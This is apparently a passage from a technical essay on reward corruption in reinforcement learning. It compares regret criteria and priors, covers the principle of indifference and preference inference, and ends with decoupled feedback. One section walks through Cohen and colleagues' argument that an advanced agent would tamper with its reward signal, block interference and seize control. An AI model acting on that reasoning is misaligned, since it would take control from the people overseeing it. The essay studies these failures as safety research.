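The average is a good test if the prior matches how often each kind of failure occurs and if losses in one place can be offset by gains in another. Suppose a company runs 1,100 robots in houses with the readings 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the true rewards vary between houses as the robots' posterior predicts. The robot loses 2/3 per step in about 100 houses, 1/3 in about 200, and nothing in the other 800. The company may accept that. If all the robots share one sensor design, however, the faults may occur in every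 house or in none. The average loss across possible designs is still 0.121, but the company has only one design and could lose 2/3 per step in all 1,100 houses.

The average is also a poor guide when situations that were rare in the prior turn out to be common. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, where they train a simulated mouse to search mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner does almost as well, on average, as one that looks for the cheese, because few of the training mazes have the cheese anywhere else.

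Training for the highest average reward can provably produce the corner-seeking mouse if mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. Suppose 1% of the training mazes distinguish them, and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 90% of the mazes in later use distinguish the goals, and a mouse with the wrong goal loses more than 0.5 in each of them, it can lose more than 0.45 on average. A mouse trained to within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 under any mix of the same mazes. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on a fixed mix of mazes, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

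This is a good argument for worst-case regret as a test, but the remedy wouldn't work for the robot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, and they acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in such cases. In their main theorem the mouse also sees which maze it is in, so it can learn a different response to each one, and zero regret is possible. The robot gets the same readings whether its sensors work or two of them have failed, so practice in both kinds of house wouldn't teach it to tell them apart.

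Everitt and colleagues argue that the worst case matters because, in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers. That would be very unlikely if states were corrupted at random. They compare this with sorting algorithms that are fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on particular bad ones. A programmer who can't rule out the bad lists needs to know how slow the algorithm can get.

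Randomly placed corruption that raises the reading can also attract an agent. Suppose a hundred rooms are worth 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the sensor in one randomly chosen room is stuck at 1. Usually, two rooms then read 1. An RL agent that chooses between them at random ends up in the room with the broken sensor about half the time, although only 1% of the rooms have one, and it loses about 0.25 per step on average. A CR agent whose prior describes this fault correctly can infer that one of the two top readings is false, so it usually goes to the room that reads 0.99 and loses only 0.01.

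The CR agent succeeds here because of what it knows about the fault. In the class that Everitt and colleagues construct, the fault can also push the best room's reading to the bottom of the scale, so the agent can't safely trust any reading.

A weakness of worst-case regret is that it ignores how probable the worst environment is. The CR agent's worst-case regret in the three-room house is 2/3 whether the agent assigns the true rewards (1, 2/3, 1/3) a probability of one in eleven or one in a billion. Most engineers would accept a one-in-a-billion risk if their own tests of the sensors supported that number.

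## When the prior is uniform or nearly so

The theorem about two corrupt states holds for the RL agent under any prior. For the CR agent it needs a condition on the prior, because the proof starts from a preferred room and a robot that rates all the rooms equally doesn't have one. Everitt and colleagues require one state to come out strictly ahead after some possible set of readings. Write $V_\mu(s)$ for the true reward that the agent expects in state $s$ once it has seen the reading that environment $\mu$ shows in every state. Then some environment $\mu$ in the class and some state $s^*$ must satisfy

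$$V_\mu(s^*) > V_\mu(s') \quad\text{whenever } s' \neq s^*.$$

This is the strict-preference condition. One set of readings that satisfies it is enough, even if the agent is undecided after all the others.

In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues add that if the class is "non-trivial", the priors that meet the condition have Lebesgue measure 1 in the space of all priors, but that "some highly uniform priors may fail the condition". Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume to any finite number of dimensions, so the exceptions have zero volume. An example with a two-room house shows that these exceptions aren't safe, so a designer can't protect a robot just by giving it a uniform prior.

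### Two rooms and a tie

The smallest case the theorem covers has two risky rooms, both of which may be corrupt. The possible rewards are 1/2 and 1, and the high-reward condition means that at least one room is worth 1. If the robot visits both rooms and reads 1/2 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, three true reward functions are consistent with these readings.

| Explanation | True reward, room 1 | True reward, room 2 | Loss per step in room 1 | Loss per step in room 2 |
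|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings right | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both rooms worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings swapped | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

With equal weights on the three explanations, the expected true reward is $(\tfrac12 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6$ in room 1 and $(1 + 1 + \tfrac12)/3 = 5/6$ in room 2. The only other readings the theorem's class allows, 1 in room 1 and 1/2 in room 2, produce the same tie. A prior that gives equal weight to every combination of true rewards and readings therefore fails the strict-preference condition.

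Now let $w$ be the weight on "readings right", given what the robot has read, and split the rest equally between the other two explanations. The expected true rewards are

$$\text{room 1: } 1 - \frac w2, \qquad \text{room 2: } \frac34 + \frac w4,$$

and they are equal only at $w = 1/3$. At $w = 0.34$ the robot expects 0.830 in room 1 and 0.835 in room 2, so it trusts the readings and stays in room 2. At $w = 0.32$ it expects 0.84 and 0.83, so it distrusts the readings and stays in room 1. Further visits only repeat the same readings, so neither robot ever changes its mind.

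The trusting robot loses 1/2 at every step if the readings are swapped, and the distrustful robot loses 1/2 at every step if they are correct. This loss equals the theorem's $1 - 1/n$ for $n = 2$.

### Why ties take up no volume

Room 1's expected reward minus room 2's equals half the weight on "swapped" minus half the weight on "right". The explanation in which both rooms are worth 1 cancels because it adds the same amount to each. The rooms tie exactly when the weights on "swapped" and "right" are equal.

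Each possible assignment of weights to the three explanations corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one explanation. The ties form a straight line from the "both rooms worth 1" corner to the middle of the opposite side. A line has no area, so the ties have measure 0.

The same reasoning works for any finite class. After a given set of readings, two states $s$ and $s'$ tie when

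$$\sum_{\mu} b(\mu)\,\big(\dot R_\mu(s) - \dot R_\mu(s')\big) = 0,$$

where $\dot R_\mu$ is the true reward function of $\mu$ and the sum runs over the environments that show those readings. This is a linear equation in the prior weights. Its solutions fill a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the space of priors, unless every coefficient in the equation is 0.

A prior fails the condition only if it produces a tie for first place after every possible set of readings, not just one. In the two-room house there are six combinations of true rewards and readings, so the priors over them form a five-dimensional space. A prior that fails must satisfy one equation for each of the two sets of readings, so the failing priors form only a three-dimensional subset of that space.

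The coefficients are all 0 when two states have the same true reward in every environment that fits the readings. If all the rooms in a house are always worth the same, they tie under every prior, but no policy can lose anything. "Non-trivial" presumably excludes such classes.

Permanent ties can be harmful in other classes. If each room in the two-room house has a twin that always has the same true reward and reading, the best room always ties with its twin, so no prior meets the condition. A robot with $w = 0.34$ still settles in one of the rooms with a reading of 1 and still loses 1/2 per step if the readings are swapped.

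The measure claim also needs a finite class, although Everitt and colleagues define the CR agent for any countable class. In infinitely many dimensions, a ball contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size. If volume doesn't depend on position, either the small balls have volume 0 or the large one has infinite volume, so Lebesgue measure has no useful counterpart there. Uniform priors have a similar problem, because no distribution that obeys the standard axioms can spread probability evenly over a countably infinite list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Neither problem arises for the theorem's class, which has finitely many rooms and reward values.

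### What the agent does in a tie

With equal weights on the three explanations, the robot is indifferent between all policies once it has seen both rooms. Its behavior then depends on how its designers break ties, as in the house where any corruption was possible.

The robot can lose 1/2 per step if it always takes the first room on its list and the readings are right, or if it always takes the room with the higher reading and the readings are swapped. Choosing by an even coin flip reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1/4 per step. No policy can guarantee less, because the losses in the two cases always add up to 1/2. The regret still grows linearly with the number of steps. Flipping once and staying in the chosen room has the same expected regret as flipping at every step, but the robot's loss will then be either zero or 1/2 per step.

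The pattern holds for $n$ risky rooms if all of them may be corrupt and the prior gives equal weight to every combination of true rewards and readings. All the rooms tie, and a fixed tie-break can cost $1 - 1/n$ per step, exactly what the theorem gives for an agent with a strict preference. Choosing a room uniformly at random costs at most half as much. The lowest true rewards that the high-reward condition allows are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, with an average of $(n+1)/(2n)$, so the random robot loses at most

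$$1 - \frac{n+1}{2n} = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

per step. This is 1/4 with two rooms and 0.495 with a hundred.

The strict-preference condition gives Everitt and colleagues a particular room $s^*$ to make nearly worthless in their proof. If the prior doesn't pick out such a room, a fixed tie-breaking rule will. The agent fails because the readings cannot separate the explanations, whether or not there is a tie.

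Near a tie, the CR agent also passes up a large reduction in worst-case regret that would raise average regret only slightly. At $w = 0.34$, staying in room 2 has an average regret of $0.33 \times \tfrac12 = 0.165$ per step and a worst case of 0.5. Splitting time evenly between the rooms raises the average to 0.1675 and halves the worst case to 0.25. Most designers would accept the extra 0.0025 per step, but an agent that maximises expected true reward won't.

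### Equal weights without a tie

A uniform prior doesn't always produce a tie. In the three-room house with readings of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, equal weights on the eleven possible reward functions gave room 3 an expected true reward of 0.879, against 0.727 for each of the other rooms. That prior therefore meets the strict-preference condition.

The preference comes from the limit of two corrupt rooms. Sixteen reward functions satisfy the high-reward condition, and the limit rules out the five that disagree with the readings in every room. Because the reading in room 3 is 1, the room is worth less than 1 under each of those five functions, and 8/15 on average. Removing them raises the room's expected value.

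If all three rooms may be corrupt, the five return to the list. The full list of sixteen is symmetric between the rooms, so each room has an expected true reward of $37/48 \approx 0.771$. The limit on corruption therefore has no effect in either of the tied houses. A robot that uses equal weights will favour the highest reading once it is told that at least one of its three sensors works, even if it isn't told which.

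### Equal weights on what?

The idea that alternatives should be given equal probability when nothing favours any of them goes back at least to the early theorists of games of chance. The economist John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921, though he was wary of it. Its best-known difficulty is that the probabilities it assigns depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

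The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives Keynes's example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for green, yellow and blue. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* adds the probabilities for three colours and gets 3/2, which exceeds the maximum of 1.

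The three explanations in the two-room house raise the same problem as the three colours. If a designer gives each explanation the same probability as its negation, the probabilities of the three explanations add up to 3/2. A designer who asks about only one explanation avoids the contradiction, but where the robot ends up then depends on which one the designer chose. In the table, the probability of "not right" or "not swapped" is split equally between the other two explanations.

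| Alternatives with equal weight | Weight on right / both worth 1 / swapped | Expected reward, room 1 | Expected reward, room 2 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three explanations | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.833 | Tie |
| Readings right or not | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.750 | 0.875 | Room 2 |
| Readings swapped or not | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.875 | 0.750 | Room 1 |

Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to a finite list of alternatives that can't be split further. "Not red" splits into blue, yellow and so on, so it doesn't qualify, and neither does "readings not right". But "readings swapped" splits too, since an engineer could divide it into a wiring fault and a software fault. With four alternatives at 1/4 each, the robot has the weights in the last row of the table and goes to room 1. The University of Pittsburgh page describes using a finest division as a solution that initially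 appears to work.

One could argue that a CRMDP has a definite finest division, because an environment consists of a transition function, a true reward function and a corruption function. Under this division, the explanations remain tied in the two-room house because each is compatible with four corruption functions, but the numbers change in the three-room house.

Each of the three sensors there can turn three possible rewards into three possible readings, which makes 27 mappings per sensor, one of them the working sensor. With at most two corrupt rooms, the number of corruption functions that produce the readings depends on how many of those readings are right:

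- 217 if all three are right,
- 153 if two are right,
- 81 if only one is right.

One of the eleven reward functions is in the first group, three are in the second and seven are in the third, so 1,243 environments fit. With equal weights on all of them, the probability that the readings are right rises from 1/11, or 9%, to 217/1,243, or 17%. These same weights gave room 3 an expected true reward of 0.913 instead of 0.879.

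Everitt and colleagues note that they could equivalently have defined a CRMDP by its true and observed reward functions, leaving the corruption function implicit. Every policy has the same regret under both definitions, but a prior that is uniform under one is not uniform under the other.

The finer count isn't obviously more neutral either. Only one of the 1,243 environments has three working sensors. In the other 216 with correct readings, at least one sensor is faulty but happens to report the right number, as a sensor stuck at 1 does in a room worth 1. After three ordinary readings, an agent whose prior seems to express ignorance is therefore almost certain that at least one sensor is faulty.

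Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference assigns these different probabilities. Continuous quantities don't even have a finest division to which the principle could be applied. Bas van Fraassen's example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over side length, 1/4 if we spread it over the area of a face, and 1/8 if we spread it over volume.

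A robot could face the same difficulty. Suppose its true reward in a risky room is the area of a square patch it can clean there, between 0 and 1, and its sensor gives no information about that area. The expected reward is 1/3 if all side lengths are equally likely, but 1/2 if all areas are equally likely. If a safe room is worth 0.4, the robot stays there in the first case and leaves for the risky room in the second.

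The division can also determine whether an agent learns anything about other sensors from checking one. Suppose three sensors each either work or don't, and the robot gives equal weight to all eight patterns. If engineers check one sensor and find that it works, the probability that another works remains 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of working sensors (0, 1, 2 or 3) and then divide that weight equally among the patterns with that number. With this prior, the robot can generalise from the same check, which raises the probability that another sensor works from 1/2 to 2/3.

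Philosophers still disagree about how damaging these problems are. According to *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space*, whether the principle is valid remains undecided, because no one has proved that a consistent mathematical version exists or that none can. The principle does seem sensible when a prize is behind one of three doors. But a designer still has to choose how to divide the possibilities before the robot can have a uniform prior, and in these houses that choice can change where the robot goes.

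### Measure 1 and the priors people choose

Because the priors meeting the condition have measure 1, a prior drawn at random, or changed slightly at random, will almost surely meet it. In the two-room house, for example, adding a small random error to each weight in the tied prior will almost surely make the robot prefer one of the rooms. Rounding in a computer could have the same effect.

The measure-zero priors are still among the ones people are most likely to pick, because people choose round numbers and symmetrical weights rather than drawing priors at random. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's probability judgments lean toward equal weights on whatever events the question lists, and suggests that a typical assessor starts from equal weights. Engineers asked about "working" and "faulty" may therefore give a higher probability of a working sensor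 than engineers asked about "working" and four kinds of fault.

The measure claim has one advantage over a uniform prior: it still holds after a change of scale. Smoothly stretching the space of priors changes volumes, but it can't give volume to a set that had none. Claims about what most priors do are much less secure. In the triangle of weights on the three explanations, the priors that favour room 2 fill half the area. On the line where $w$ runs from 0 to 1 and the other two explanations share the rest equally, they fill two thirds of the length.

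Some critics of the principle of indifference recommend imprecise probabilities instead of a single prior. In complete ignorance, these may range all the way from 0 to 1. A robot that admits every possible weighting of the three explanations can conclude only that each room's expected true reward is between 1/2 and 1, so it needs a further rule for choosing. If the rule is to maximise the lowest expected reward, the robot splits its time evenly and gets at least 3/4 per step. This is the same policy that minimised worst-case regret in the tie. Asking people for such ranges does not solve the problem of division, however, because in the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained judges' lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the possibilities were divided.

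The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring equal probabilities only for problems that are equivalent given what one knows. His requirement doesn't lead to the tie in the two-room house. If the rooms differ only in their labels, the robot should reason the same way when we exchange the labels. This exchanges the true rewards and the readings together. Correct readings therefore remain correct and swapped readings remain swapped, so the requirement allows any value of $w$.

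The tie requires a stronger symmetry, in which readings that rank the rooms correctly are as probable as readings that rank them backwards. Keynes called for equal probabilities only when there is "no known reason" to favour one alternative. But someone who installs a reward sensor usually has a reason to expect it to be right more often than backwards.

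## When the prior favours honest or simple explanations

A designer who expects a sensor to be right more often than backwards can build that expectation into the prior. The robot then favours the explanation that the sensor is right, even when its readings fit both explanations equally well. How well this works depends on where the designer's expectation came from.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, notes that a Bayesian can always analyse a model with an identification problem if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. But the data are uninformative about some quantities, so the posterior for those quantities is the same as the prior. Beliefs about an unidentified quantity can still change, but only if the prior links it to something the data are informative about.

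### A suspiciously good reading

Suppose 2% of rooms have a fault that makes the sensor show 1 all the time, and the true reward in those rooms is 0. In all other rooms the sensor is honest, and 5% of these honest rooms are worth 1. The robot enters a new room and reads 1. The probability that the room is corrupt becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.02}{0.069} \approx 0.29,$$

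so the room's expected true reward is 0.71. If the robot knows a safe room worth 0.9, the CR agent goes there. It loses 0.1 per step if the reading was right, and avoids a loss of 0.9 per step if it was false.

One reading raised the probability of a fault from 2% to 29% because the prior links faults to high readings. If a faulty sensor instead shows a random number, with the same spread of readings as the honest rooms, a reading of 1 is equally likely with or without a fault. The probability of a fault then stays at 2%, as in the cases Poirier describes. If a faulty room is still worth 0, the expected true reward after a reading of 1 is 0.98, and the robot stays. In the first version it moved to another room, although the reading and the overall rate of faults were the same.

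In the first version, further readings in the same room would only repeat the first, so they would not change the odds of a fault. A robot that wrongly treated each reading as an independent draw, 20 times as likely to be 1 in a corrupt room as in an honest one, would multiply those odds by 20 with each reading and be 99% sure of a fault after three.

Visiting more rooms doesn't help much either. After enough visits the robot can work out that 6.9% of rooms read 1, but it can't tell how many of those are faulty and how many are really worth 1. A fault rate of 0.5%, with 6.4% of the rooms with working sensors worth 1, would also give 6.9%. The probability of a fault after a reading of 1 would then be only 7%, and the robot would stay. Someone has to tell the robot the fault rate, for example after inspecting a few hundred sensors.

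Poirier also warns about improper priors, whose weights add up to infinity. Statisticians use them to express ignorance, but in a nonidentified model the posterior can be improper too. Suppose each reading is the sum of the true reward and a sensor error, and the prior gives equal weight to every real number for both. After a reading of 5, every true reward is still as plausible as every other, so the robot can't compute an expected reward. A CRMDP avoids this problem because its rewards are bounded.

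### Trust and maximum regret

A prior that favours honesty more strongly makes the agent more trusting. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which such a prior leads to the greatest possible regret. The agent in their example uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and the corruption affects its perception of the person whose preferences it tries to infer.

There are two rooms. The agent can move to either one, or it can wait and let the person's action influence where they go. Whenever it waits in room 2, it sees the person act as if to stay there, yet half the time they end up in room 1. Two hypotheses explain this:

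- The person prefers room 1 and tries to get there, which works half the time. The agent misperceives the action because room 2 is corrupt.
- The person prefers room 2 and tries to stay, which works half the time. The agent's perception is correct.

Both hypotheses predict the same observed actions and the same 50% rate of moving. Room 1 gives the agent no evidence, because the person can't affect the chance of moving from there to room 2. If the agent considers corruption less likely than correct perception, its best inference is that the person prefers room 2. It then stays there forever, and if room 2 is corrupt, it suffers maximum regret.

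Suppose the preferred room is worth 1 and the other 0, and the prior assigns 90% probability to correct perception. Staying in room 2 then has an average regret of 0.1 per step, compared with 0.9 for staying in room 1, but its worst-case regret is 1.

The example is relevant to a dispute among AI safety researchers. Some argued that these agents are immune to reward corruption because they use their senses only as evidence and have no incentive to corrupt it. Others argued that they are as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learners. Everitt and colleagues show that the agents can fail, but add that the example is much more complicated than the one for an RL agent, so they may be less vulnerable.

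The construction works only if the two success rates happen to match. Suppose the person's attempts to leave room 2 worked 80% of the time under the first hypothesis, while the second still predicted a move half the time. If the agent then saw 16 moves in 20 attempts, the evidence would favour corruption by about 47 to 1. Prior odds of 9 to 1 against corruption would become odds of about 5 to 1 in favour. A reward sensor stuck at 1 can mislead an agent without such a coincidence.

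### Letting simplicity choose

A designer picked the 2% and the 90%. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence, could give a prior that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of sensors. The usual formal version measures a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, and halves the prior weight for each extra bit.

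A simplicity prior will often favour the hypothesis that reward sensors are honest. "Every sensor works" is probably a slightly shorter description than "every sensor inverts the reward". If the difference is five bits, the robot's prior favours working sensors over inverted ones by 32 to 1. This breaks the tie that equal prior weights can leave, in the direction most engineers would choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the razor does worse when the evidence is human behaviour. They imagine a learner that must infer what a person wants and already knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is what they would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Since people make systematic mistakes, the learner must also infer a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into behaviour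 and contains all the person's biases. Any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$ fits.

The planner has the same role as the corruption function in a CRMDP, since each determines what the learner sees for a given true reward. For any reward function, some planner maps it to the person's actual behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore carry the No Free Lunch theorem over to this setting, with the same factor of one half.

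Consider someone who cares about their health but eats cake every evening. Each of these pairs fits the behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed in the evening | Health | To skip the cake |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they do, cake included |
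| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what they do |
| The weak-willed planner, negated | Health, negated | To damage their health |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate, and prove that they are among the simplest that fit:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the person's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more bits to become a program for the policy.
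2. A few more bits turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the third row of the table, one needs a loop that finds the largest reward and a check on whether an action matches the policy.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most some small constant $c$ more complex than the simplest pair.

The last row follows from a similar argument. Negating both the planner and the reward function takes few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the person's preferences and their opposite have similar complexity.

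The argument also requires the sensible pair in the first row to be much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it, but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Any sensible pair has to include answers to such questions, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

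If the conjecture is right, the simplicity prior gives the sensible explanation almost no weight. A pair that needs 200 more bits than a degenerate pair gets about $6 \times 10^{-61}$ times the degenerate pair's weight. If the three degenerate pairs have equal weights, their rewards cancel and the learner is indifferent between all actions. If the third row gets slightly more weight than the fourth, the learner concludes that whatever the person does is what they want, and serves the cake. The third row corresponds to a working sensor, since it treats the person's behaviour as free of mistakes.

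### How much does the simplicity result prove?

Two pairs of similar complexity can have very different prior probabilities. If $c$ is 10 bits, the prior odds between them can be as high as 1,024 to 1. The argument about negated preferences is therefore consistent with a simplicity prior that favours health over illness, or the reverse. It implies that any such advantage comes from a few bits of programming convention.

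Those conventions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language, the right pair could have the one-character description "0" while all other pairs had extremely long descriptions. They assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and note that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. The assumption seems fair for ordinary programming languages, and anyone who designed a special language to escape the result would first have to know the right answer.

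In most standard languages, for instance, finding the action with the largest reward takes only a short loop.

Other measures of simplicity work little better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the third row, because its planner has to run the person's policy once for every possible action. The second row isn't penalised, since it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then use the second row in some situations and the third row in others to divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function as required.

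A more natural objection is that people constantly infer what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions go beyond simplicity, and people can't have learned them from observation alone.

Examining how a person makes decisions might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to let him win and judge from his confidence that she is behind. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her decision procedure would show which one she has, but only to someone who knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour. Identifying those parts is hard even in a computer program, and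 harder in a brain.

### The message and what it refers to

An agent that learns its goal from rewards faces a similar choice of explanations. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider people who send a large reward because something in the world pleased them. The agent may conclude instead that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

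In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box (the distal model) or as the number the camera reads (the proximal model). Both models fit all past data if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

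The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model fails. Under the proximal model, the best long-term plan is to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

This distal model has no room for false readings, whereas a CR agent can also consider the possibility that the paper has fooled the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 1:

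| Hypothesis | Predicted reading | True reward | Prior | Posterior after a reading of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box counts, and readings are always right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The box counts, and paper can fool the camera | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Whatever the camera sees counts | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The last two hypotheses are indistinguishable, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. The expected true reward is $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.37$ with the paper in place, against 0.3 without it. The CR agent leaves the paper up even though it assigns probability 0.9 to the reading being false, because the paper doesn't lower the true reward if only the box counts.

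The answer changes if tampering prevents the agent from doing something useful. Suppose the agent could raise the number on the box to 0.8 by working, but not while it holds the paper. It then prefers the work unless the third hypothesis has a probability above 5/7, or about 71%. A prior that strongly favours the box therefore protects against tampering only when the tampering gets in the way of useful work.

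### When would an agent tamper?

In the interview, Cohen bases the prediction that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward on six assumptions:

- It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
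- Experiments are cheap.
- Its range of possible actions is rich enough that it could probably take over the world.
- A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

The third assumption is a condition on the prior, and a preference for simple models can make it hold or fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a reward signal that someone could intercept, so Cohen expects the assumption to fail there. An agent that works in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity and simplicity gives less protection. If the proximal model took 100 extra bits, the agent would have no reason to spend any time testing it. At three extra bits, it would have an eighth of the distal model's weight, and a quick test could be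 worthwhile.

The interviewers suggest training the agent on cases where paper covers the camera and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers need some signal to tell it this, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is only slightly more complex and fits just as well. He concedes that enough interventions like this might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like people to study the idea.

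Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the agent's actions instead. Their agent uses the reward signal to learn a utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to wirehead. The constraint is defined in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading. Removing this incentive is a separate task from interpreting a sensor that has failed on its own, as in the shower example.

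Cohen's argument doesn't apply to some other agents because they break one of its assumptions. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little to gain from an experiment that uses up several of them. Cohen has also designed an agent that doesn't plan the way the second assumption describes, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

The interviewers raise a different objection, from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", that training selects agents by their reward without making them want reward. A breeder can select dogs that do a trick well without the dogs learning why they were chosen. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and it can interfere with that observation. To him, "it just wants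 to win at chess" means that the agent is convinced reward comes from winning at chess. He thinks an agent that must learn its goals as it goes would need an enormous built-in bias to stay convinced of something like that. Whether training produces such a bias is an empirical question that the argument from indistinguishable models can't settle.

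## When rewards can be checked from other states

A prior can favour one explanation of the shower's reading, but the robot can't use it to test that explanation. Further readings don't help, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the robot sees a room's reward only while it is in that room. All its information about the shower's reward therefore comes from the suspect sensor there. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the observed reward in one of them is far above the true reward, nothing the robot sees elsewhere can contradict it.

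Now suppose a person in the kitchen, where the robot's sensors work, tells it the true reward for showering. An answer of 0 rules out the good shower, and an answer of 1 rules out the short circuit. No reading in the shower could settle the question, but either answer does, even if the prior odds had been a million to one.

### Which states can observe which

Feedback is decoupled when the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. In the formal model, each state $s$ has its own observed reward function $\hat R_s$. While in $s$, the agent receives a randomly chosen state $s'$ and $\hat R_s(s')$, the reward of $s'$ as observed from $s$. The observation is blank if the agent can't learn about $s'$ from $s$.

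We can draw this as a graph with an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ whenever the observation isn't blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself. With decoupled feedback, several arrows can lead to the same state, so the agent can compare what it learns in the kitchen about the shower with what it learns about it in the hall.

The limit on corruption also has to change. Some states are still safe and at most $q$ of the risky ones are corrupt, but a corrupt state is now an unreliable place to observe from. Being in the shower may distort what the robot learns about any room, but it doesn't distort what the robot learns in the kitchen about the shower. Everitt and colleagues consider this a natural assumption for faulty senses, since a sensory fault depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about.

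### Two states, one of them possibly corrupt

An example from Everitt and colleagues has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. An agent with decoupled feedback observes the rewards of both states from each state, and both times it sees 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in, and sees 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each possible true reward function.

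| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states required, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states required, ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | Both | State 2 |
| 1 and 1 | Both | State 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

With decoupled feedback, only the first row is possible. With ordinary feedback, the first three are.

The ordinary agent can still choose well in this example, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining rows. Its uncertainty can hurt its performance if there is also a safe state worth 0.5. If the agent stays in state 2 when states 1 and 2 are both worth 0, it gets 0.5 less reward at every step than it would in the safe state.

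The decoupled agent succeeds because the two sets of observations agree. If it had observed a reward of 0 for state 1 from one state and a reward of 1 from the other, it would know that one of the two observations was corrupt but not which.

### The majority vote

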